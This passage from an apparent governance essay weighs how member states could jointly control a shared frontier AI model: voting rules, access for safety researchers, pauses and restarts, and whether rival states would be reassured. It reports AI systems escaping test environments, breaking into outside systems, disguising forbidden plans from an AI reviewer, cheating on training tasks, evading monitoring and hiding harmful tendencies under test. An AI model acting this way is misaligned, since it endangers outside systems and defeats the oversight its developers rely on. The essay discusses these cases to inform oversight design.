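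*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is more specific, though it concerns a project belonging to the US government alone. A board of technical experts would have to approve any large training run that crosses a new computing threshold, and any internal use of a finished model for certain kinds of research. The board would vote at four points: before the main training, after it, before the project's own staff use the model, and whenever the model is to get access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. In a six-of-nine project, four votes per model would add less than five days of waiting.

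Writing the safety cases could take much longer. Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet write a complete one for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project with this rule would probably have to pause.

For a joint project, a division like the following would keep the number of votes small:

| Operation | How often | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on small models | Constantly | None, only a log entry |
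| Restarting an interrupted run with unchanged software | Several times a day | Standing permission |
| Inspecting or retraining a copy inside the site | Many times a day | Standing permission with limits |
| Training above a new computing threshold | A few times a year | Six founders |
| Adopting a new version for regular use | A few times a year | Six founders |
| Connecting the model to new systems | A few times a year | Six founders |
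| Moving weights out of the site | Almost never | Six founders, every time |

The members could go further and vote only on moving the weights. This would cause almost no delay, but the host could then train private versions of the model inside the building and use them there without asking anyone.

### Standing permissions and duty officers

With a standing permission, the members agree once to a class of operations. Six founders might allow, for thirty days, any retraining experiment that runs on listed machines, uses at most 1,000 chip-hours and deletes the altered copy at the end. The sealed software would enforce the limits and record each experiment, and researchers would not have to wait for approval each time.

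Some urgent decisions need human judgement. For these, each founder could keep a duty officer at the site who may approve requests without first consulting their government. If each officer has a 95 percent chance of answering within an hour, at least six approvals arrive within the hour 99.9 percent of the time. Leaving everything to one contractor, as Intelsat's members did with COMSAT in the early years, would be faster still.

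All these arrangements give up some of the control that joint custody was meant to provide. A contractor has to obey its own government. A host can mislead or pressure a duty officer, and the officer's government may learn of a bad decision only after the machines have carried it out. Under a standing permission, whoever runs the experiments can do anything the limits allow.

Even small experiments can change a model considerably. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using about 2,400 training examples to remove much of the bad behaviour from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With as few examples, a dishonest host might be able to make a model favour the host's own firms. Member states should therefore let researchers test such changes freely, but should vote before an altered copy replaces the approved model.

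Software could also check requests against the limits. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents proposed training methods, and a separate AI model had to read and approve the code for each one before it ran, and again after any edit. A later review found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in eight of those cases the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the disguised plans was among the best-scoring methods. However, an intelligence service would try hard to avoid detection, and the researchers note that their agents did not.

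### What safety researchers need

Custody rules affect safety researchers more than ordinary users because safety research often involves looking inside a model or changing it. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors cannot examine a model rigorously if they can only ask it questions and read the answers. Casper and colleagues said auditors should also be able to inspect the weights and activations, retrain the model and learn how the developer built it. They also discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks.

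The research of 2026 has made heavy use of such access:

| Work | What researchers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) | Run the model forwards and backwards, and read and change its activations |
| Fine-tuning tests | Train many copies and compare them |
| Tests with safeguards off | Remove filters and weaken refusals, without necessarily seeing the weights |
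| Repair | Return to an earlier version, retrain it and install the result |
| Live monitoring | Read activations while the model works |

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a good example of interpretability research. For each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The researchers wanted to know which words the numbers in a middle layer incline the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. They measured how a tiny change in each number would affect the numbers in the last layer. If raising a number by 0.01 raises one in the last layer by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, the effects are 3 and 1, and the average is 2. They averaged over 1,000 texts and collected the results for each layer in a table called J:

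J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in the middle layer)

Multiplying a middle layer's numbers by J predicts their typical effect on the last layer. The model's final step then converts this prediction into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the high-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In some safety tests the method produced "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When they suppressed these internal signals, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had otherwise concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick".

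A member that suspected a hidden loyalty in the shared model would want this kind of evidence. It would not be conclusive, because the method is approximate and in its basic form finds only ideas that a single token can express. But nobody could apply the method from the model's answers alone, because the researchers had to work backwards through the layers to calculate J and change the activations while the model was running to suppress a signal.

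Even the results of such research can be hard to take out of a sealed building. If a model has 100 layers and holds 16,384 numbers per token, the tables for all layers fill about 54 gigabytes. Sending them would take 12 hours at the outgoing limit of 10 megabits per second considered earlier. They also contain information about the weights that might help a thief. The researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside and take out only short reports.

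Repairs take many attempts. In Chen and colleagues' work on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data and tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65 percent in an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. If the attempts had run one at a time and each had needed a six-of-nine vote, the voting would have added about 54 days.

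Some safety research requires making a model worse on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large model on 80 practice tasks that a model could cheat on. The resulting model was willing to break out of a simulated test environment, attack simulated outside computers and give advice on biological weapons to get a high score from an automated grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment helped to identify cheating during training as a cause of dangerous behaviour, but it created a model that no member would want another to keep. A vote before such an experiment and witnesses to the model's deletion would be worth a day's delay.

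### Three ways to let researchers in

A sealed research environment would keep the weights inside while researchers from all member states sent in code and data. Much of this year's work could be done this way. Claude Sonnet 5 could only supply training data, so it did not need to read the weights of the model it was repairing. In the experiments on smaller models, a separate program evaluated each trained model and returned the scores. But outside researchers could not freely investigate the cause of a strange result, and someone would have to check both the incoming code and the outgoing reports.

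The members could instead share a smaller model, built with the same methods, and let every laboratory use it without restriction. This would be quick and fairly safe, but the findings might not hold for the large model. The target models in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues had 2 to 7 billion weights, and the repairs still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The largest open model that the agents worked on directly had 72 billion weights, and a joint model with a trillion would be about 14 times larger.

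Some faults also appear only in new kinds of systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work on tasks for long periods failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests from them. Researchers with only a small, older model could not have found these failures.

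International teams with security clearances could work on the large model directly. They would make the fullest use of it, but could also learn the most about how to copy it. RAND's limit of 20 people who can make copies would allow about two for each of nine founders. The team would also depend on the host government. The American order of June 2026 covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar order could send most of an international team home overnight.

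A joint project would probably need all three. Most researchers could develop their methods on small models and then test them on the large one in the sealed environment. A small cleared team would investigate cases that nobody could explain from outside.

Researchers with full access to a model can still miss a fault. Anthropic had complete control of its own models, but it admitted in its later analysis of the summer's incidents that its checks before release had not revealed how serious the misbehaviour was.

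### Would a quorum have helped in 2026?

Supporters of joint custody can argue that some delay is useful because a vote forces people outside the development team to look at the evidence. Four founders can stop a run that the other five would risk, and every member can send its own testers. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 allow a rough test of these claims.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Both companies stopped some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

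| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Changes to its practice tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk practice tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
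| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

The companies made all these decisions themselves, without a vote from any outsider. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August under its own safety rules and "voluntarily informed" the US government, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

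The companies also disagreed in public about the need to stop. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on 19 August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reported that less than two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own training, making it the second leading developer to do so. The pause had lasted several weeks, so it had probably begun before the Axios article appeared. If members of a joint project had to approve each restart, they would have known about the pause at the time.

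A vote before training would have been much less likely to prevent the incidents. Both companies' tests had missed important faults, so the members would have read the same reassuring reports and probably approved.

### Who stops the machines

A quorum vote is too slow to stop an incident in progress. Under OpenAI's new rules, on-call teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. A six-of-nine vote would usually take a day.

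Stopping a training run should therefore require less approval than restarting it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it. One designated colleague would carry out the order, having had no prior contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour. If the concern looked credible, it would go to the board within a few more hours. Only the board could approve a long pause or a restart, perhaps by a supermajority.

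Letting any staff member stop the run risks false alarms and sabotage. If 1,000 staff each stopped it by mistake once in 20 years, there would be 50 stops a year. If every restart required a six-of-nine vote, the project would lose 54 days a year. If the duty officers could clear obvious mistakes within an hour, it would lose about two days. The full vote could then be reserved for stops they failed to resolve.

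### Who restarts them

A quorum could have made the most difference to the restarts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company resumed its large run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape test environments and reach the internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed on 1 October.

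Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Under a six-of-nine rule, four founders could have kept the model off until someone had verified the fixes. If that had taken another month, the project would have fallen behind by a little over one point on Epoch's index, a delay that seems worth accepting to know that the monitoring works.

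The same four founders could also block a harmless run to win an argument about money. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to questions of technical safety. A joint project could also require anyone who opposed a restart to name the test that would change their vote, though a government that wanted to obstruct could keep inventing new tests.

After the July incident, OpenAI examined each research workload separately before letting it resume. The nine member governments could not vote on every such detail, so they would do better to agree on a standard and have inspectors apply it.

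Compulsory review can also be careless. During its spring freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its practice tasks for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities for cheating. It had been producing new tasks faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Officials from nine countries could easily make the same mistake, especially if their governments were impatient for the next model.

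### Keeping repair possible during a stop

A badly designed stop could keep researchers from fixing the problem that prompted it. If four founders let the lease described earlier run out, the machines would delete the readable weights, and researchers could no longer run the model to find out what had gone wrong. In August, by contrast, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, while many other workloads remained paused.

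A joint project could issue two leases, one for training and normal service and one for a small, isolated group of machines used for repair work. Four founders could then let the main lease expire without ending the research. The repair machines would need a strict limit on computing power, because a host that had lost its normal service might otherwise use them to run the model for itself.

Some repairs could go ahead without a vote. When Anthropic noticed in February that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, it went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the practice tasks and continued. Returning to a version members have already approved adds little risk, so a standing permission could cover it. But the project would have to keep the earlier versions and protect each one as carefully as the latest.

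### More testers, more test sites

Joint custody would probably bring in more independent testers, since each member would want its own experts to check the model. They might find faults the developer had missed. But nine national test centres would also create more places where a testing accident could happen. Anthropic's three July cases happened at a testing partner, with the normal safeguards deliberately switched off. In another case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

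The members could reduce this danger by bringing the testers to one shared site. Anthropic now asks its partners to run cybersecurity tests without an internet connection by default, and to check before each test that the environment is closed. Before testing begins, the model should try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. At a shared site, the members could enforce these rules for every national team and still let each team choose its own questions and publish its own findings.

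## Whether rival states would be reassured

Even if testers from nine countries all find the model safe, one of their governments could still fear what another will do with it. Joint custody can calm this fear only if members expect the arrangement to last after the model has made some of them much stronger. Since the 1980s, political scientists have debated when a state will reject a deal that benefits it because a rival would benefit more.

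### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states watch their position as well as their income, because no higher authority protects them from each other. He described the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. In the earlier example, the shared model added 3 percent to one member's output and 6 percent to a rival's. The first member then values the deal at 3 − 3k and refuses it if k is above 1. Grieco expected k to be high between old adversaries and in military matters, and low between friends with a common enemy.

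Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows. In a simplified version of his argument, a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others. If there are only two states, gaining 3 while the partner gains 6 counts as a loss of 3. If there are nine and the seven outside the deal gain nothing, the eight other states gain an average of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, so the same deal puts the state 2.25 ahead. Snidal accepted that relative gains can block cooperation when only two states matter.

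AI is close to a contest between two states. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of computing at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, which gives the United States 88 percent of the computing outside China. If China weights other states' gains by their shares of that computing, it ends up about 2.3 behind when it gains 3 and the United States gains 6. Canada faces the same American lead in computing but has much less reason to fear it.

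Robert Powell, also in 1991, explained where the fear comes from. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but a partner that gains more now may use its advantage to attack later. Suppose an attacker would win a prize worth 100, and unequal gains raise its chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. If it would lose 55 in the fighting whether or not it won, its expected result rises from −5 to +5, and the weaker state has good reason to refuse the deal. If it would lose 80, its expected result is −20 even with the advantage, so the weaker state can safely accept.

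For a shared AI model, Powell's condition is probably the most important of the three. Nuclear weapons make an open attack on China or the United States extremely dangerous for the attacker. A model that can break into computer networks makes some kinds of attack much easier and less risky, and one that could find a rival's missile submarines would weaken nuclear deterrence. Rivals therefore have more reason to worry about unequal gains as the model becomes more capable.

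### Equal access, unequal gain

A member with more chips can run more copies of the same model. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing and China has 15, and the shared model doubles the value of each unit. The table also shows two other ways to divide the benefit.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared model | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | 60 |
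| Each runs the model on its own chips | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 | 120 |
| The same, after the United States gives China 15 units of computing | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 | 60 |
| A common service adds 20 to each | 95 | 35 | 2.7 to 1 | 60 |

When each country uses its own chips, the ratio stays at five to one but the gap doubles. In 1989 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared contests that depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources with contests that depend on the difference. If the ratio decides, the American chance of winning is 75 ÷ 90 = 83 percent before and 150 ÷ 180 = 83 percent afterwards. If the difference decides, a possible formula is

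chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02 × gap))

where e is about 2.718 and 0.02 is an invented value. The American chance then rises from 77 to 92 percent. Fixed thresholds have a similar effect. If it takes 100 units to search a country's power grid for weaknesses, the shared model enables the United States to do so but not China.

To keep the gap at 60, the United States would have to transfer a fifth of its computing. It would still be better off than without the model, but its fivefold lead would shrink to twofold. Any smaller transfer would still lower the ratio and widen the gap, so the United States could cite the ratio as evidence that it had lost, and its rival could cite the gap.

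A common service with equal quotas avoids transferring chips, which is a reason to prefer it to giving each member a full copy. However, the United States would have to accept an equal share of machines it had mostly paid for, and the benefit would disappear if members could run equally good models of their own on their remaining chips.

### Promises a stronger state might not keep

Members might agree on a fair division and still not trust it to last. In 1995, James Fearon described this commitment problem as one reason states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. A state that expects to be much stronger later can't credibly promise to hold back once it is.

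Suppose a strong state and a weak state produce 100 a year in partnership, but only 40 a year each if they separate. If they stay together, after two years the strong state will be powerful enough to keep 90 of the 100 each year. Over ten years, the weak state gets 400 by leaving now. Even if the strong state gave it the whole 100 in each of the first two years, staying would bring it only 2 × 100 + 8 × 10 = 280. The weak state therefore leaves, although an equal split would have given each of them 500. Powell showed in 2006 that bargains break down in this way when power shifts so quickly that no advance payment can make up for it.

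Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, but then had no access to the bomb. Britain had agreed in 1943 to combine its research with the project, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. In 1946 Congress, few of whose members knew about the 1944 agreement, passed a law that ended the collaboration. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

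Britain and the United States were close allies throughout, but that did not solve the commitment problem. Britain could recover because its scientists had learned a lot in America and an American lead of several years did not threaten its survival. A member of a joint AI project may have less time to recover.

Reassurance therefore depends on timing. Let d be the time until the partners notice a betrayal, r the time they need for an effective response, and D the time until the betrayer's lead is too large for any response to matter. The partners are safe only if

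d + r < D

The response must also harm the betrayer more than the betrayal benefits it in the meantime, as in the earlier calculation of when a host would profit from seizure. Finke gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. The other times in the table are invented, and a lead is assumed to become decisive after nine months.

| Betrayal | Noticed after | Response takes | In time? |
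|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure, partners have a copy and spare chips | 0 months | 1 month | Yes |
| Open seizure, partners have a copy but must build a data centre | 0 months | 12 months | No |
| Secret copying, partners have spare chips | 6 months | 1 month | Yes |
| Secret copying, partners must build a data centre | 6 months | 12 months | No |
| Secret copying that nobody discovers | Never | – | No |

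Spare chips save more time here than faster detection does, so members that want to be safe should pay for spare chips at home before paying for more elaborate logs.

Of the three times, D is the hardest to estimate. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, as they did in the decade to 2023, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much computing. Forethought also considers a future in which American leaders take seriously the possibility of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. At that rate, a three-month lead would be equivalent to having about 18 times as much computing, and no partner could build a data centre quickly enough to respond. Forethought thinks those leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter only about as much as electricity or the internet did, but a cautious government would have to plan for the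 faster gain.

### What custody of one model leaves out

Even a complete usage log covers only the project's own machines. A member could train another model elsewhere, possibly one larger than the shared model. Forethought's ban on unapproved outside training runs starts at 10^27 operations. A run of that size would take about 320,000 H100 chips 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. That is more than the Chinese total that Abecassis and colleagues counted in October 2025, but only about 30 percent of the American total. The United States could therefore hide such a run among its commercial data centres more easily than China could.

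The run also becomes easier to hide every year. If methods continue to improve at the earlier rate, about 40,000 chips will be enough for the same result two years later. The organisation can change the threshold, but the draft treaty does not list this, or the approval of outside training runs, among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could therefore approve its own national training runs and refuse everyone else's.

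Custody of the weights also does not control what engineers know. William Penney worked at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, before he led the development of the British bomb. Engineers from a joint AI project could likewise go home and build a national model. This may reassure the weaker members, since a state that could rebuild the model within a year has less to fear from exclusion. But it also makes secret national programmes easier. Sharing the project's methods widely protects members if others break their promises, but makes leaks more likely than keeping the methods in compartments would.

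The next model may matter more than the current one. If the treaty covers only a model with a particular fingerprint, a member could train a better version and claim that it was new. The rules should extend to any model trained from the shared weights or on the shared model's answers, or developed with substantial research help from it. Such help would be hard to prove, because an idea suggested by the model looks the same as an engineer's own.

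Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, to be replaced by permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members benefited from a similar clause. But the smaller founders of an AI project might have to renegotiate just after AGI had given the United States an enormous advantage. They would be safer if the interim rules stayed in force until six founders had agreed on new ones.

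### Votes, shares or a model of one's own

Forethought wants to limit the leading state from the start. It argues that the two main benefits of an international project are a monopoly on AGI development, which leaves time to slow down when necessary, and a lower risk that the leading country becomes a dictatorship. It expects each partner to fear losing power and demand checks on the others, and the median leader of a group of democracies to be less tempted by authoritarian rule than a single leader might be. This is the only proposal here that directly addresses the commitment problem, because its split keys and shutdown switches are supposed to work even after the United States changes its mind.

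The proposal offers much less to China. A country in good standing that has not joined would receive paid access to some models, a small stake and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If every country qualified, China's free stake would be about 0.9 percent. If it joined and bought the entire 23 percent on offer, it would hold almost 24 percent, but the nine founders could still outvote it on everything with their 67 percent. In return, China would have to stop training frontier models without permission, giving up its own means of defence for a promise from states that would soon be much stronger.

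The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on ownership instead. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments. A single country might hold up to 20 percent of the shares. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, and some data centres would be abroad, where other states could seize them if the United States broke its promise.

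Bostrom argues that courts and investors have long experience with property rights, whereas nobody has tested a treaty for sharing AGI. Rich and influential people in many countries would also have a reason to resist a government takeover of the company, because they would lose money. He also argues that shareholding would spread the gains more widely than an American state project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans.

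Shares may give a rival very little control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000, and countries that reject an agreed AI framework can buy only ordinary shares. If 10 of 100 shares are founders' shares and China owns 20 ordinary ones, China has 0.2 percent of the votes. Property rights are also less secure between adversaries. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Iran never received any uranium from its stake in Eurodif.

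Bostrom concedes that the American government might restrict sales of the best models, and that rivals such as China might therefore continue their own projects even if they owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them. He claims only that investment would make rivals somewhat less desperate to win, and that governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts. This is plausible, and the plan does not require any state to give up its national programme first.

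The remaining option is for each state to have its own model, which no partner could withdraw. The state would then not have to rely on another's promises. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyberdefence, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can cut off even its allies. This is a strong argument for China to keep its own models, since it already has competitive developers. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely because each owner could retaliate. Two states with independent AI models might similarly deter each other from attacking, although nobody knows whether a weaker model could survive a first strike by a stronger one.

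Most states cannot afford the protection of their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a programme that costs $1 billion now would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion in three years. They advise smaller countries to combine guaranteed access, models that run on local machines and pooled regional development. They point out that most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings, which a country can fix without owning a frontier model. National models would also encourage a race, since each government would see the others' progress as a reason to hurry.

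### Allies inside, rivals outside

Belfield proposes that the United States develop frontier AI with its allies and private companies, in a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Partners in that programme paid different amounts and received different levels of access. In the AI partnership, the allies would contribute money, chip-making capacity, energy and researchers. The computers would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the decisions after consulting the allies.

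Belfield would leave China out of the joint project, since he considers its membership neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage and theft. But he argues that allied membership could reassure Beijing, because an American president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to tell each other about the size and timing of training runs, and they could pass some of this information to China, along with edited risk assessments. Later they might accept inspections like those in the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia.

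This argument depends on how much the allies can see and stop. If they have no votes and American agencies guard all the machines, the president would not need their agreement. Belfield says dissatisfied partners could leave, but if they left after the model was built, the United States would still have it. An allied project would reassure China more if it included the shutdown rights Forethought proposes, or at least permanent allied inspectors at every site.

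Allies and rivals would come to joint custody from different starting points:

| Question | Allies such as Japan and the Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|
| What would Washington lose by cheating them? | Military cooperation and chip-making equipment | Trade and a channel for talks |
| How could they respond? | By withholding supplies | With their own models, chips and armed forces |
| Would they trust sealed American hardware? | Probably, if their inspectors could examine it | Hardly |
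| What is the main risk of admitting them? | More places where the model could leak | Theft by an intelligence service |

The allies have more reason than China to trust the United States but less power to punish it. Joint custody would help protect them in an ordinary conflict, such as a trade dispute in which Washington threatened to restrict the model. It would help less in an emergency, when they would still depend on American military protection. China could retaliate against a betrayal without the project's help, but it would have to trust chips and certificates that Washington could order an American company to falsify.

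The United States would also give up more by admitting China than by admitting other states. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sharing a frontier model would remove much of that lead at once, even if China never copied the model, because Chinese researchers could use it to improve their own.

To a rival, an alliance may look more threatening than a single country. Snidal argues that unequal gains are easier to accept in a world of many independent states. If nine of them combine their chips and researchers, China faces one large bloc, and the contest is again between two sides. An allied project would therefore need to offer China something it could check for itself, such as the number of chips in use at declared sites.

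### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The talks of autumn 2026 covered far more limited matters. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. After the Washington summit later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents. InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

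On 23 October, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "jointly develop and govern" AI, but he went on to speak of common rules and standards and did not propose a shared model (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A month earlier, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with US-China talks alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing would presumably object to a project in which the United States held 52 percent of the votes.

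Some Chinese scholars have gone further than their government on safety. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for "red lines", including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Their statement concerned limits on separate national programmes and did not call for joint ownership.

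The American position leaves little room for joint development. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. The experts VOA interviewed expected the two countries to set up a system for reporting incidents but not to cooperate on technology. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for both countries at present.

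In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網.

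None of these accounts mentions joint training or custody of a model. The talks could still help each side see what the other is doing, which is the first requirement of reassurance. A government that receives prompt notice of an escaped AI agent is less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. But an incident channel depends on voluntary reports, and a state that had secretly copied a model or started a hidden training run would not report it.

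Even honest reporting will take preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Joint custody would require all of this, plus inspectors whom both sides allow into their data centres.
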